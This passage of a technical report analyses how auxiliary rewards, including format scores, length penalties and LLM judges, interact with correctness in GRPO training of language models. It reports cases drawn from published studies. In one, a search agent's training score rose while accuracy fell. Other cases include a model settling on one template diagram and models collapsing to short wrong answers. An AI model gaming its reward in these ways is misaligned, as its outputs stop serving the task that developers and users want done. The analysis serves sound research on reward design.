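Imagine that a model works a problem out half of the time and otherwise answers at once. Worked answers are right 2% of the time and well formatted 30% of the time, because long answers give more chances to break the format. Immediate answers are never right but are well formatted 70% of the time. Overall, 1% of answers are correct and 50% are well formatted, as in the calculation above. The average rewards are

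worked: 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.08

immediate: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

Training therefore makes immediate answers more common. If the share of worked answers falls from 50% to 5%, overall accuracy falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that a group of eight contains a right answer to learn from then falls from 7.7% to 0.8%.

The policy with the highest expected reward is still the one that gives worked answers. With practice, these might be right 80% of the time and always well formatted, for an average reward of 1.0, while immediate answers can never earn more than 0.2. Early updates lead away from the better policy because they reflect what each kind of answer earns before the model has learned to produce it well.

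*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a small mathematical version of this problem. A policy has to learn the right action in each of two situations, and a shared parameter makes progress on one partly undo progress on the other. If p is the probability of the right action in a situation, the gradient for that situation has the factor p(1 − p), so whichever is ahead improves faster and can push the other down. More than half of the poor starting points, where both probabilities are near zero, lie in a region where only one of the two improves.

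When the first skill is nearly complete, its gradient fades and the second can recover, but by then the second has become so rare that learning almost stops. With eight skills instead of two, Schaul and colleagues saw a series of such plateaus, each far longer than the last. The plateaus disappeared when either the skills shared no parameters or the training data no longer came from the policy itself.

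In this model the plateau is long but temporary, because the only stable end point is a policy that has learned both skills. However, the model assumes average updates over unlimited samples. A real run has a fixed budget and trains only on the answers it samples, so a long enough plateau is as bad as a permanent one.

The analysis also explains why supervised examples help. A model that learns from given answers does not have to find them first, so the factor p drops out and the gradient is proportional to 1 − p. At an accuracy of 1%, this gradient is a hundred times larger than the one from reinforcement learning.

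### What a format reward can and cannot teach

Hou tested the extreme case by training OLMo-2 for 80 steps with a reward only for well-formed answers and none for correctness. Training started from the prompt with three examples, and the share of well-formed answers rose to 97%, so the reward was close to its maximum. Accuracy rose from 18.3% before training to 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs with different random seeds, compared with 44.4% in a run with an exact correctness checker.

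Rewarding format alone raised this model's measured accuracy by between a sixth and a third as much as the real checker did. Part of that gain may come from less random sampling rather than better arithmetic, since the untrained model is roughly twice as accurate when it always takes the most probable token as when it samples at random.

In this experiment, Hou at first used the training reward for validation too, so the logs of the format-only runs listed format rates near 100% as accuracy. This error in the evaluation code looked like reward hacking. Validating every run with the exact checker, whatever its training reward, fixed the error.

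A moderate format reward can be necessary. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025), a model turns written optimisation problems into code and is rewarded both for code that runs (the format reward) and for a correct result. When format carried half the weight, performance fell to 48.5% because the model wrote simple programs that ran but did not solve the problem. When format carried too little weight, successes were too rare to guide early training. An easy reward helps the model start learning, but becomes a problem if the model can keep earning it without learning to solve the task.

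### Verma's search agent

The most detailed account of such a failure comes from a practitioner's book. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy had stopped improving, and the agent often answered from memory or ignored what it found. Verma then built a weighted sum of five scores:

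- F1, with a weight of 1.00, measures how far the words of the answer overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1.
- Grounding adds a bonus when the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages.
- Cost subtracts points for tool calls and turns.
- Redundancy subtracts points for repeated or similar queries.
- Action validity subtracts points for malformed tool calls.

F1 was the primary score, and the other four counted whether or not the answer was right. The run went as follows, where exact match is the share of held-out questions with an answer identical to the reference:

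| Step | Training score | Exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8% | grounding improving |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | collapsed | poor | outputs grew and hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | collapsed again | poor | length limit already doubled |

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose while exact match fell by 6.9 points. This looks like a misplaced optimum, where the policy gets more reward for worse answers. The timeline suggests that the agent learned to make one query per question, rather than to look busy and search a lot, as Verma describes. Penalties on cost and repetition encourage single queries, but many of the test questions need two or three searches. Some of the gap may also come from F1, which gives partial credit to answers that exact match counts as wrong.

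The collapse at step 1,302 was different because the training score fell too, so the policy was no longer trading accuracy for reward. Verma first blamed the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. The book concludes that the structure of the reward was the root cause, but the failed fix only rules out the length limit. An earlier version of the agent had already produced steadily less varied samples during training, which can also end a run.

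### The smooth gate

Verma's remedy was to scale the auxiliary scores by correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − action penalty)

Each term in the brackets has its own weight, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a probability. The gate is the multiplier F1 × σ(F1), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer therefore gets no reward for being well grounded.

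The book's more convincing argument for a smooth gate over an on/off one is that a partly right answer gets partial credit, so the rewards in a group differ more often. Another of the book's arguments is that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but the policy gradient never differentiates the reward and only uses it to scale the update.

Partial credit can also allow priority inversion. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 beats a plain one with an F1 of 0.7 if its auxiliary scores add up to more than about 0.64. The gate also switches off the penalties on wrong answers, so a wrong answer after twenty searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one. And if nearly every answer has an F1 of zero, as Verma warns, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the auxiliary scores.

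Verma then changed one part of the design at a time. One part was Clip-Cov, which is meant to keep sampling varied by limiting updates on tokens that the policy already favours and that have high advantages.

| Run | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 only, no auxiliary scores | collapsed with excessive searching; stopped near step 600 |
| Weighted sum without the gate | survived, but performed worse and declined |
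| Gate without Clip-Cov | survived, with erratic accuracy and worse results on multi-step questions |
| Gate fixed at a constant | the worst of the four, in the book's ranking |

These results weaken the simplest explanation, that the extra scores caused the collapse, because the run with F1 alone also collapsed. Verma suggests that several different scores keep the agent learning, because when one stops distinguishing between answers, another may still do so. The run with the ungated sum did not collapse this time. The gate seems to have improved the agent's answers, as the book concludes, but the ablations give no reason to think that a run needs it to avoid collapse.

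Tests of the individual auxiliary scores are unfinished. The run without the grounding score ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty near step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

The measurements are also unreliable. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per data set, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on the TriviaQA quiz questions in that comparison, but 55.6% when tested on 500 questions. Two evaluations of that version of the agent, both with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book does not resolve the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the main 6.9-point fall under discussion.

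Establishing a 5-point difference would take about 16 seeds per design, by the book's estimate, but the ablation table lists only one run for each. Two of the headline results credited to the gated agent, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, are also credited to rewriting the search tool's description, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate. The book is one author's account of one agent and is unusually candid about its gaps, but it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring it.

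### When more weight gives less quality

Raising the weight on the score that matters seems the obvious remedy. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, using a task where the model turns a written description of a business process into a diagram. Programs scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (16 notation rules), readability (15 measures that mostly favour simple diagrams) and fidelity (7 measures of similarity to a reference diagram). Of the three, fidelity is the closest to correctness.

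They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with a close relative of GRPO, sampling four diagrams per description. An invalid diagram earned −1. One reward weighted the three scores equally, and three others gave one score three times the weight of each of the rest. The results below are for models that had first learned from example diagrams:

| Reward | Llama: syntax | Llama: readability | Llama: fidelity | Qwen: syntax | Qwen: readability | Qwen: fidelity |
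|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Syntax tripled | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 |
| Readability tripled | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
| Fidelity tripled | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 |

On Llama, emphasising any one score lowered that score. On Qwen, emphasising readability improved readability and fidelity but lowered syntax, while emphasising fidelity lowered fidelity and raised readability. Rombach and colleagues explain this by how accessible each score is. A model can always draw a simpler diagram to raise readability, but fidelity depends on a reference that it never sees while writing.

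The Llama failure is a case of stalled learning by the test at the start of this section. The policy trained with the reward that tripled the weight on syntax produced valid diagrams that average 0.68 under that reward. The policy trained with equal weights produced fewer invalid diagrams, and its valid ones would average 0.86 under the same reward. The model could therefore have learned a much better policy, but training with the tripled weight did not find it.

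Qwen similarly settled on one small template for every description when the researchers kept equal weights but replaced the penalty for invalid diagrams with a zero. Readability rose to 0.964, while syntax stayed at 0.750 with almost no variation and fidelity fell to 0.547. Rombach and colleagues say that the template achieves a high reward, but its three scores average 0.75, compared with 0.79 for diagrams from the run with the penalty.

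The study recommends equal weights as the default, but its evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests. Each model wrote one diagram for each of 105 test descriptions, and the scores cover only the valid diagrams. Llama produced 102 valid diagrams with equal weights but only 38 with the fidelity weight tripled.

The researchers also ran the equal-weight reward twice, in two separate implementations of the same formula. Llama's syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869, a sizeable difference for identical rewards. When Llama started without the example diagrams, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839. The lower score almost matches the collapsed score under the reward that tripled the syntax weight, so equal weights did not prevent the collapse. Also without the example diagrams, the reward that tripled the fidelity weight produced the most valid diagrams and the highest scores for syntax and fidelity.

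## What length terms do to accuracy

Length competes with correctness more often than any other auxiliary score. Every answer has a length, so a length term can give different rewards to answers that the checker scores the same. Shortening is also easy to learn, because the model only has to stop sooner. And hard problems tend to take long reasoning. In *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 13,200 on AIME-24, a much harder 30-question exam.

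Not all of those tokens are useful. On AIME-24, the model's correct answers averaged 245 reasoning steps and its wrong answers averaged 736. A length term may therefore remove pointless loops or necessary reasoning. The token count falls in both cases, so the count alone doesn't show which was removed.

### What each form pays a wrong answer

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists the formulas of many published length terms. The target-length form comes from *Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025). In the simplified table below, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ_max is the maximum length and w is the weight.

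| Form | Reward | What a short wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | c − w × ℓ/ℓ_max | about 0, while a long one earns as little as −w |
| Target length T | c + w × (1 − distance from T ÷ T), with no bonus beyond 2T | almost 0 if very short, up to w near the target |
| Hard budget B | c if ℓ ≤ B, otherwise 0 | 0, like every other wrong answer |
| Relative to the group | c + w × (0.5 − position), where position runs from 0 for the shortest answer to 1 for the longest; wrong answers get the penalty but no bonus | 0, while the longest wrong answer earns −0.5w |
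| Right answers only | c × (1 − w × ℓ/ℓ_max) | 0, like every other wrong answer |

GRPO counts only differences within a group, so a penalty on long wrong answers works like a bonus for short wrong ones. The linear and group-relative forms therefore train the model to make its wrong answers shorter. A hard budget and a length term applied only to right answers avoid this because they give all wrong answers the same score. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes applying the term only to right answers as a common choice. Li, Lou and colleagues propose a variant that divides the task reward by 1 + 0.33 × (length ÷ the group's average length). A right answer of average length then gets a reward of 0.75, and a wrong one still gets 0.

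### When it pays to give up

The choice between a careful and a quick policy also arises on a single problem, where a model can reason for ℓ tokens and be right with probability p, or guess at once and be right with probability q. Under a linear penalty, reasoning earns more only if

p − q > w × ℓ/ℓ_max

With a length penalty weighted at 0.2 and a maximum of 3,072 tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning must raise the chance of a right answer by 6.5 percentage points to offset the penalty. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and never by guessing. Reasoning then scores 0.05 − 0.065 = −0.015 on average, and an instant wrong answer scores about 0, so giving up scores higher. If the penalty applies only to right answers, reasoning averages 0.05 × 0.935 = 0.047 and scores higher than giving up.

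Hard problems fail this condition first because they combine a low chance of success with long reasoning. *PACE* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which the model is certain to succeed if it reasons long enough. Even then, reasoning increases the total reward only if the penalty per token is below 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the length the problem needs. A single penalty low enough for the hardest problems gives the model little incentive to keep its reasoning short on easy ones.

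### A collapse under a small penalty

The clearest failure comes from a baseline run by Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OrderGrad*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with GRPO, using the reward correct − 0.2 × ℓ/3072. The margin of this reward is 0.8, so every right answer outscores every wrong one. The results below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 1,024 attempts |
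|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 85.9% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 42.3% | 84.1% |
| GRPO with the length penalty | 15.7% | 36.3% |
| OrderGrad with a length penalty | 40.3% | 86.7% |

The penalised model's outputs collapsed into short answers, and the model became less accurate than it was before training. It also lost most of its ability to find a solution by repeated sampling.

This was probably stalled learning and not a misplaced optimum. Even if every answer from the correctness-only model used all 3,072 tokens, that model would earn 0.423 − 0.2 = 0.223 under the penalised reward. The collapsed model earns at most 0.157. (The accuracies come from test benchmarks, so this is only an estimate of the rewards on the training problems.)

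OrderGrad, a method proposed by Parmas and colleagues, rewards correctness in the best two of every four answers and penalises length only in the two longest. It kept nearly all the accuracy and eliminated the extremely long answers, so a length term need not cause a collapse. But the baseline used a single coefficient, and the experiment does not isolate which part of the training went wrong.

A heavier penalty can also do less harm. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained three Qwen3 models on MATH with the reward correct − ℓ/6144, which charges 2.5 times as much per token:

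- The model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote gradually shorter answers until about step 35. Then their length collapsed, and accuracy fell substantially.
- The 4-billion model's answers shortened at first and then grew again, because its wrong answers stayed long. More and more of its outputs contained no final answer at all.
- The 8-billion model's answers became steadily shorter, with only a modest rebound late in training, and the answers it completed stayed accurate.

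The weight was the same in all three runs, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. Initial accuracy does not explain them well either, since even the smallest model solved 86% of MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, before this training.

### How much of the loss comes from the optimiser

Liu and colleagues argue that length penalties mostly lose accuracy because of the training algorithm. They used the simplest penalty, a hard budget of 4,000 tokens, and trained the 7-billion DeepSeek model and a smaller version of it on about 40,000 competition problems. Under plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME-24 kept falling. They traced the fall to three faults:

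- The budget makes advantages noisier. Their variance was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 16,000. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's own, recovered about three points of accuracy at a similar length.
- Clipping blocked updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The model's outputs became less varied, and a higher upper limit for clipping prevented this.
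- At the start, nearly half of the prompts had sixteen answers that all scored 0. Later, about 40% had sixteen that all scored 1. The final recipe discards both kinds of prompt and samples others to replace them.

The last of these changes is the best evidence for their argument. Without it, answers shrank to about 2,000 tokens, even though going below 4,000 earned no extra reward.

With all three changes, average length fell by 69% for the larger model, and AIME-24 accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 55.4% before training. Liu and colleagues also tried more elaborate penalties with the same recipe. These gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none beat the simple budget on both.

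However, the main comparison is with the model before this training, so gains from further training could hide losses from the budget. Li, Lou and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 49.5% on AIME-24, below the 52.4% they measured for the original model and well below the 57.1% they reached with GRPO and no length term. On MATH500 it scored 93.2%, slightly above both. Their GRPO run was longer (1,000 steps instead of 450), so the budget may not account for the whole gap. Still, the optimiser probably explains only part of the usual loss.

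Li, Lou and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the loss of accuracy to the reward. When they added a length penalty to the task reward, the model quickly wrote shorter answers, and its task reward fell at every penalty strength they tried. The two findings are compatible, because an ungated length penalty favors shorter answers even when they are wrong, while a hard budget gives a wrong answer no credit for being short.

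### Changing only the strength of the penalty

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, give the most informative comparison. Their reward pays 1 for a right answer that is at most 10% longer than the shortest right answer found so far for that problem. A longer right answer earns partial credit, and a wrong one earns nothing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model several times and changed only the partial credit:

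| Credit for a long right answer | AIME24 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens | Accuracy points per 1,000 tokens, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 | 61.4 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 | 43.1 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 14.7 |
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 | 7.2 |

Short wrong answers never earn anything here, yet accuracy still collapsed when correct answers over the length limit earned no credit. The reward's optimum was probably misplaced. Nearly all of the original model's correct answers would exceed the limit and earn nothing, while the collapsed model earns 1 whenever a very short answer happens to be right. The limit for each problem can also only tighten, so one lucky guess could make it too short for proper reasoning to ever meet.

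The last column shows the danger of judging models by accuracy per token. The collapsed model has by far the best ratio.

Whether a length term appears to reduce accuracy also depends on the baseline. With the default credit of 0.5, the model is slightly more accurate than before training and uses about 65% fewer tokens, but it scores 7.0 points lower on AIME24 and 2.6 points lower on MATH-500 than it does with a credit of 0.7.

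In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), both settings of the penalty on redundant tokens gave accuracy about six points below ordinary GRPO, which reached 42.3% with 4,461 tokens. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.08 cut average length by 21%, from 2,291 to 1,806 tokens, while accuracy barely moved, from 36.3% to 36.1%. The paper takes this as confirmation that a stronger penalty does not harm correctness, but the weaker penalty it uses for comparison had already lost most of that accuracy.

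Hammoud and colleagues found a much smaller effect on easier problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, with separate weights for correctness, length and format, and lowered the target length from 256 tokens to 87 during training. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.3 on length, the model scored 87.3% on GSM8K with 93.5 tokens per answer. Swapping the two weights gave 85.4% with 92.3 tokens.

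The swapped weights allow priority inversion. If both scores have the same maximum, a wrong answer of exactly the target length receives a higher reward (0.6 for length) than a right answer that misses the target badly (0.3 for correctness). Accuracy still ended above the original 83.6%. The model could already solve most of these problems, and they need little reasoning, so the two scores rarely conflicted.

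The shape of the length term mattered more than this swap. Hammoud and colleagues also tested a bonus that gives the full amount to any answer up to the target length, even a very short wrong one. Replacing their target-length bonus with this one lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 37.4% to 30.8% on the harder MATH500.

### How averages hide losses on hard problems

Most test problems are easier than the ones that need the longest reasoning, so average accuracy can stay high even when accuracy on the hard problems falls. Li, Lou and colleagues compared GRPO without a length term to training with a hard budget of 4,000 tokens. The budget lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on AIME24, from 41.0% to 32.5%, but by only 0.7 points on MATH500. Across all 530 problems, the loss would be about 1.1 points, because only 30 are from AIME24.

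Averaging over benchmarks instead of problems gives AIME more influence, but gains on other benchmarks can still cancel a loss on AIME. Liu and colleagues applied part of their recipe to Nemotron-8B, a stronger NVIDIA model, with a budget of 6,000 tokens. Average length fell by about 55%, and mean accuracy over five benchmarks stayed at 73.4%. But AIME-24 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, while two other benchmarks rose by more than a point. The AIME loss is smaller than one exam question is worth, so it may be noise, but the average would also have hidden a real loss of that size.

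Length terms can also reduce accuracy on easy problems. One group-relative formula penalises a correct answer according to how many standard deviations its length is above the group's average. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained with this term at a weight of 0.2, accuracy on AIME24 was 41.3%, about the same as without it, but accuracy on the easier MATH500 fell from 87.2% to 60.5%. Even a weight of 0.01 reduced MATH500 accuracy to 76.0%.

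They attribute this to how much answer lengths vary. On an easy problem, the model's answers all have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens can amount to a full standard deviation and a large penalty. On a hard problem, lengths vary so much that hundreds of extra tokens barely change the penalty. In one example, the trained model had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

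Difficulty also depends on the model. He et al. sampled 64 answers to each question and sorted the questions by how often the model was right. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model solved at most a quarter of the time or more than three quarters of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the right answers and lower for shorter and longer answers. A length term therefore has most of its effect, good or bad, on questions the model sometimes solves. Reporting accuracy separately for these questions would be more informative than giving one overall average.

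### Where length fell and accuracy held

The successful cases mostly began with models that wrote far more than they needed to. In Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, wrong answers on AIME24 shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and right ones from 245 to 108, so much of the saving came from attempts that would have failed anyway. Li, Lou and colleagues started from the same model and trained it with their division formula. It reached 60.1% on AIME24 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO without a length term.

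Answers can get shorter even when the reward has no length term. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correctness alone, its answers became 30% shorter and its average accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. The answers probably became shorter because training cut off any that were unfinished at 6,144 tokens.

Gradual pressure also helped. In experiments by Hammoud and colleagues, a fixed target of 87 tokens gave 82.7% accuracy on GSM8K, while a target that shrank to 87 in steps gave 86.2% at nearly the same length. A late penalty was not enough by itself. When they made the whole reduction in one cut halfway through training, GSM8K accuracy was 86.8%, the best of the three schedules compared, but MATH500 accuracy was 9.8%, against about 38% with three or seven smaller cuts. Overly short answers can't fully explain that drop, because the single-cut model wrote the longest answers on MATH500.

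Several methods now adjust the length term for each problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the length penalty on correct answers by how often the model solves the problem, so correct answers to hard problems lose less reward. He and colleagues compare the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of each group of answers, then reward shorter or longer answers depending on which half is more accurate. On Qwen3-4B, this gave 57.4% accuracy with an average of 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens from rewarding correctness alone.

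There is no agreement on which problems should get the weaker penalty. The bound in *PACE* allows a stronger one on easy problems, because their solutions are short. *SmartThinker* (2026) wants every right answer to keep an advantage of at least zero, and for a penalty on right answers only, this requires

w ≤ share of wrong answers ÷ (mean length score − lowest length score)

The length scores are zero or negative, so the lowest score is the largest penalty. If the denominator stays the same, the bound allows a group with one wrong answer in sixteen only an eighth of the weight it allows a group with eight wrong. It therefore tends to restrict the penalty most on easy problems, where *PACE* would raise the penalty. *PACE* is meant to stop the model from giving up on hard problems, while *SmartThinker* is meant to stop training from discouraging long correct answers.

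## Why spread, not weight, decides which score steers training

A score's weight sets how much each point adds to the reward, but its effect on training also depends on how much the score varies among the answers in a group. A judge with a fifth of the weight of correctness can therefore have a larger effect on the policy if its scores vary more than five times as much.

In the extreme case where all answers in a group get the same format score, format drops out of the advantage, whatever its weight. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that once auxiliary rewards stop varying during training, the advantages equal those from correctness alone.

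*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score close to its maximum can keep substantial influence as long as it still varies within groups. A binary score that answers earn with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 at both 5% and 95%. So if 5% of answers are correct and 95% are well formatted, the correctness and format scores vary equally, although format has only five percentage points left to gain.

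### The influence of one score

Rᵢ is score i multiplied by its weight. The score's *weighted spread*, σᵢ, is the standard deviation of Rᵢ within the group, which equals the weight times the standard deviation of the raw score. The total reward R is the sum of all the Rᵢ, and σ is its standard deviation within the group.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a score's influence by its correlation with the GRPO advantage, A = (R − mean) ÷ σ. A correlation near 1 means that the update favours almost exactly the answers this score favours. The derivation is short. Subtracting the mean does not affect a covariance, and dividing by σ divides it by σ:

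Cov(Rᵢ, A) = Cov(Rᵢ, R) ÷ σ

Because R is a sum that includes Rᵢ itself, its covariance with Rᵢ has two parts:

Cov(Rᵢ, R) = σᵢ² + Xᵢ

where Xᵢ adds up the covariances of Rᵢ with all the other weighted scores. To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide it by both standard deviations. These are σᵢ for the score and 1 for the advantage, so

correlation of Rᵢ with A = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) ÷ (σᵢ × σ)

This is Theorem 1 of Ichihara and colleagues. If the scores are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. The weight matters only through the weighted spread, so doubling a score's weight has the same effect as doubling its standard deviation. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the algebra is also exact for a small group if every quantity is computed from that group's own answers.

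Dividing by σ does not cause the imbalance, because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number leaves their correlation with any other variable unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues prove the same result for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by σ.

The divisor, σ, affects the size of the update. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) writes σ² as the sum of all the variances and covariances of the weighted scores. When scores rise and fall together, σ grows and the same lead over the group's mean produces a smaller advantage. When they conflict, σ shrinks and the advantage grows. The paper proposes a new divisor that replaces covariances with correlations. This changes how much each group counts, but within a group the same score still has the most influence.

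### How the lead changes hands

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1. A judge grades from 0 to 10 with a weight of 0.2, and its grades have a standard deviation of 2 and are uncorrelated with correctness. The judge's weighted spread is then always 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, but the spread of correctness depends on how many answers are right:

| Right answers | Weighted spread: correctness | Weighted spread: judge | Correlation with advantage: correctness | Correlation with advantage: judge |
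|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

For the second row, σ is √(0.33² + 0.40²) = 0.52, and the correlations are 0.33/0.52 and 0.40/0.52. The judge's score now has the larger correlation, although neither the weights nor the judge's grading has changed.

Correctness leads only on prompts where the policy is right between 20% and 80% of the time. As training succeeds, more prompts move above 80%, so the judge's influence tends to grow even if nobody touches the configuration. (When every answer in a group is right, correctness has no spread at all, which the next section covers.)

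In this example, a wrong answer can also outscore a right one, because the judge's weighted range is 2. Judge dominance can occur without this inversion. If the judge's weight is 0.08, its weighted range is 0.8 and every right answer outscores every wrong one. The judge still dominates in a group of 64 answers with one wrong, where its weighted spread is 0.16, compared with 0.12 for correctness.

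Judges usually favour right answers to some degree. If the judge's grades correlate with correctness at 0.5, the figures for seven right answers out of eight become 0.84 for correctness and 0.89 for the judge. Both rise because the updates that the two scores would produce now largely overlap. At a correlation of −0.5, they fall to 0.35 for correctness and 0.63 for the judge. A judge that leans towards wrong answers, for instance because they sound more confident, therefore takes away much of the influence that correctness has on the update.

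Rankings built from weighted scores have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They found that the declared weights rarely match the variables' real importance, because the variables have unequal variances and are correlated. Often, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the importance the designers declared.

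### Measuring each score's share in training logs

Developers can check for dominance with one extra calculation. For each group of answers, compute

share of score i = Cov(Rᵢ, R) ÷ Var(R)

The shares add up to 1 because the weighted scores add up to R. If the scores are uncorrelated, each score's share is the square of its correlation with the advantage. In the example above, correctness has a share of 61% when half the answers are right and 41% when seven of eight are, and the judge has the rest. The judge dominates if its share is larger than that of correctness.

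The calculation has to stay within groups. Pooling all the prompts in a batch would count differences between easy and hard prompts, which GRPO subtracts before it updates the model. GRPO also rescales every group to the same spread, so averaging the groups' shares gives the right overall figure. Exam designers have a related idea. *Nominal Weights* (Brennan, 2022) treats the "effective weights" of a test's parts as a separate topic from their nominal weights.

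Hu and colleagues give an example with four answers and three scores. Two scores have small scales and a correlation of 0.98, while the third has a large scale and little relation to either. The third score's variance alone is 91.1% of the total's variance. Its share rises to 93.3% when its covariances are included, which leaves 3.3% for each of the other two despite their strong correlation.

Shares can also be negative. For the four answers A to D in this report's first example, they are:

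| Score | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 171% |
| Format | 0.2 | 16% |
| Brevity | 0.3 | −32% |
| Judge | 0.6 | −54% |

The shares add up to 100% before rounding. A negative share means the final ranking goes against that score on balance. Here the brevity and judge scores favour the wrong answers, but the correctness score outweighs them.

Yet the same update makes the right answer B less likely. A share describes the whole group, so correctness can have a large share even when individual answers are inverted. Logs should include the shares and the number of right answers with a negative advantage.

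### Spread that teaches and spread that doesn't

A judge's grades can vary because it consistently prefers some answers to others. They can also vary at random, so that the same answer gets a 6 once and an 8 the next time. The correlation and the share include both kinds of variation, but the two kinds affect the policy differently.

Random variation does not move the policy in any particular direction on average. *Critical-State RL* (2026) proves a version of this for models that use tools over several turns, where all the decisions in an episode share one advantage, so each decision's gradient includes rewards from other decisions. If those rewards are independent and average zero, they leave the expected gradient unchanged and only add to its variance.

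The same reasoning applies if all the judge's spread in the group with seven right answers is noise. The average update then still points towards correctness. But the variance of the total is 2.5 times that of correctness alone, so the run needs roughly 2.5 times as many answers to estimate its direction equally well. GRPO's division by the larger σ also shrinks the part of the advantage that comes from correctness to 64% of its former size.

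More samples average out the noise in a judge's scores, but they make the policy follow any consistent preference more closely, whether or not the developers share that preference. Grading the same answers several times helps separate noise from preference, because any variation between repeated grades of one answer is noise.

The first main experiment by Ichihara and colleagues tests noise. It is a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses one of 50 options, or arms. Each arm has a fixed quality μ, and each choice earns three scores:

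- R₁ is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- R₂ is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of R₁.
- R₃ is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

With a group size of eight and five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved R₂ and R₃ slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO, which divides each score by its own standard deviation before adding them, improved all three scores and found a better policy sooner.

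The experiment shows noise from one score obscuring information about all three. Ichihara and colleagues describe this as GRPO favouring the high-variance score over the others, but the scores do not conflict. The average of each rises with μ, so the best arm is the same for all, and a policy cannot raise its average R₁ without raising the other two.

The published definitions let us calculate the shares for a policy that starts by choosing all arms equally often. R₁ has 103%, R₂ has −6%, and R₃ has only 3%, even though it is by far the most reliable guide to μ. Only about 9% of the total's variance reflects the quality of the arms. Dividing each score by its standard deviation raises this to about 84%, mostly because the noisiest score loses most of its weight.

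Dividing each score by its spread works here because the score with the most spread happens to be the least informative. If a score varied widely because it separated good answers from bad ones well, the division would throw away useful information.

### A translator that stopped translating

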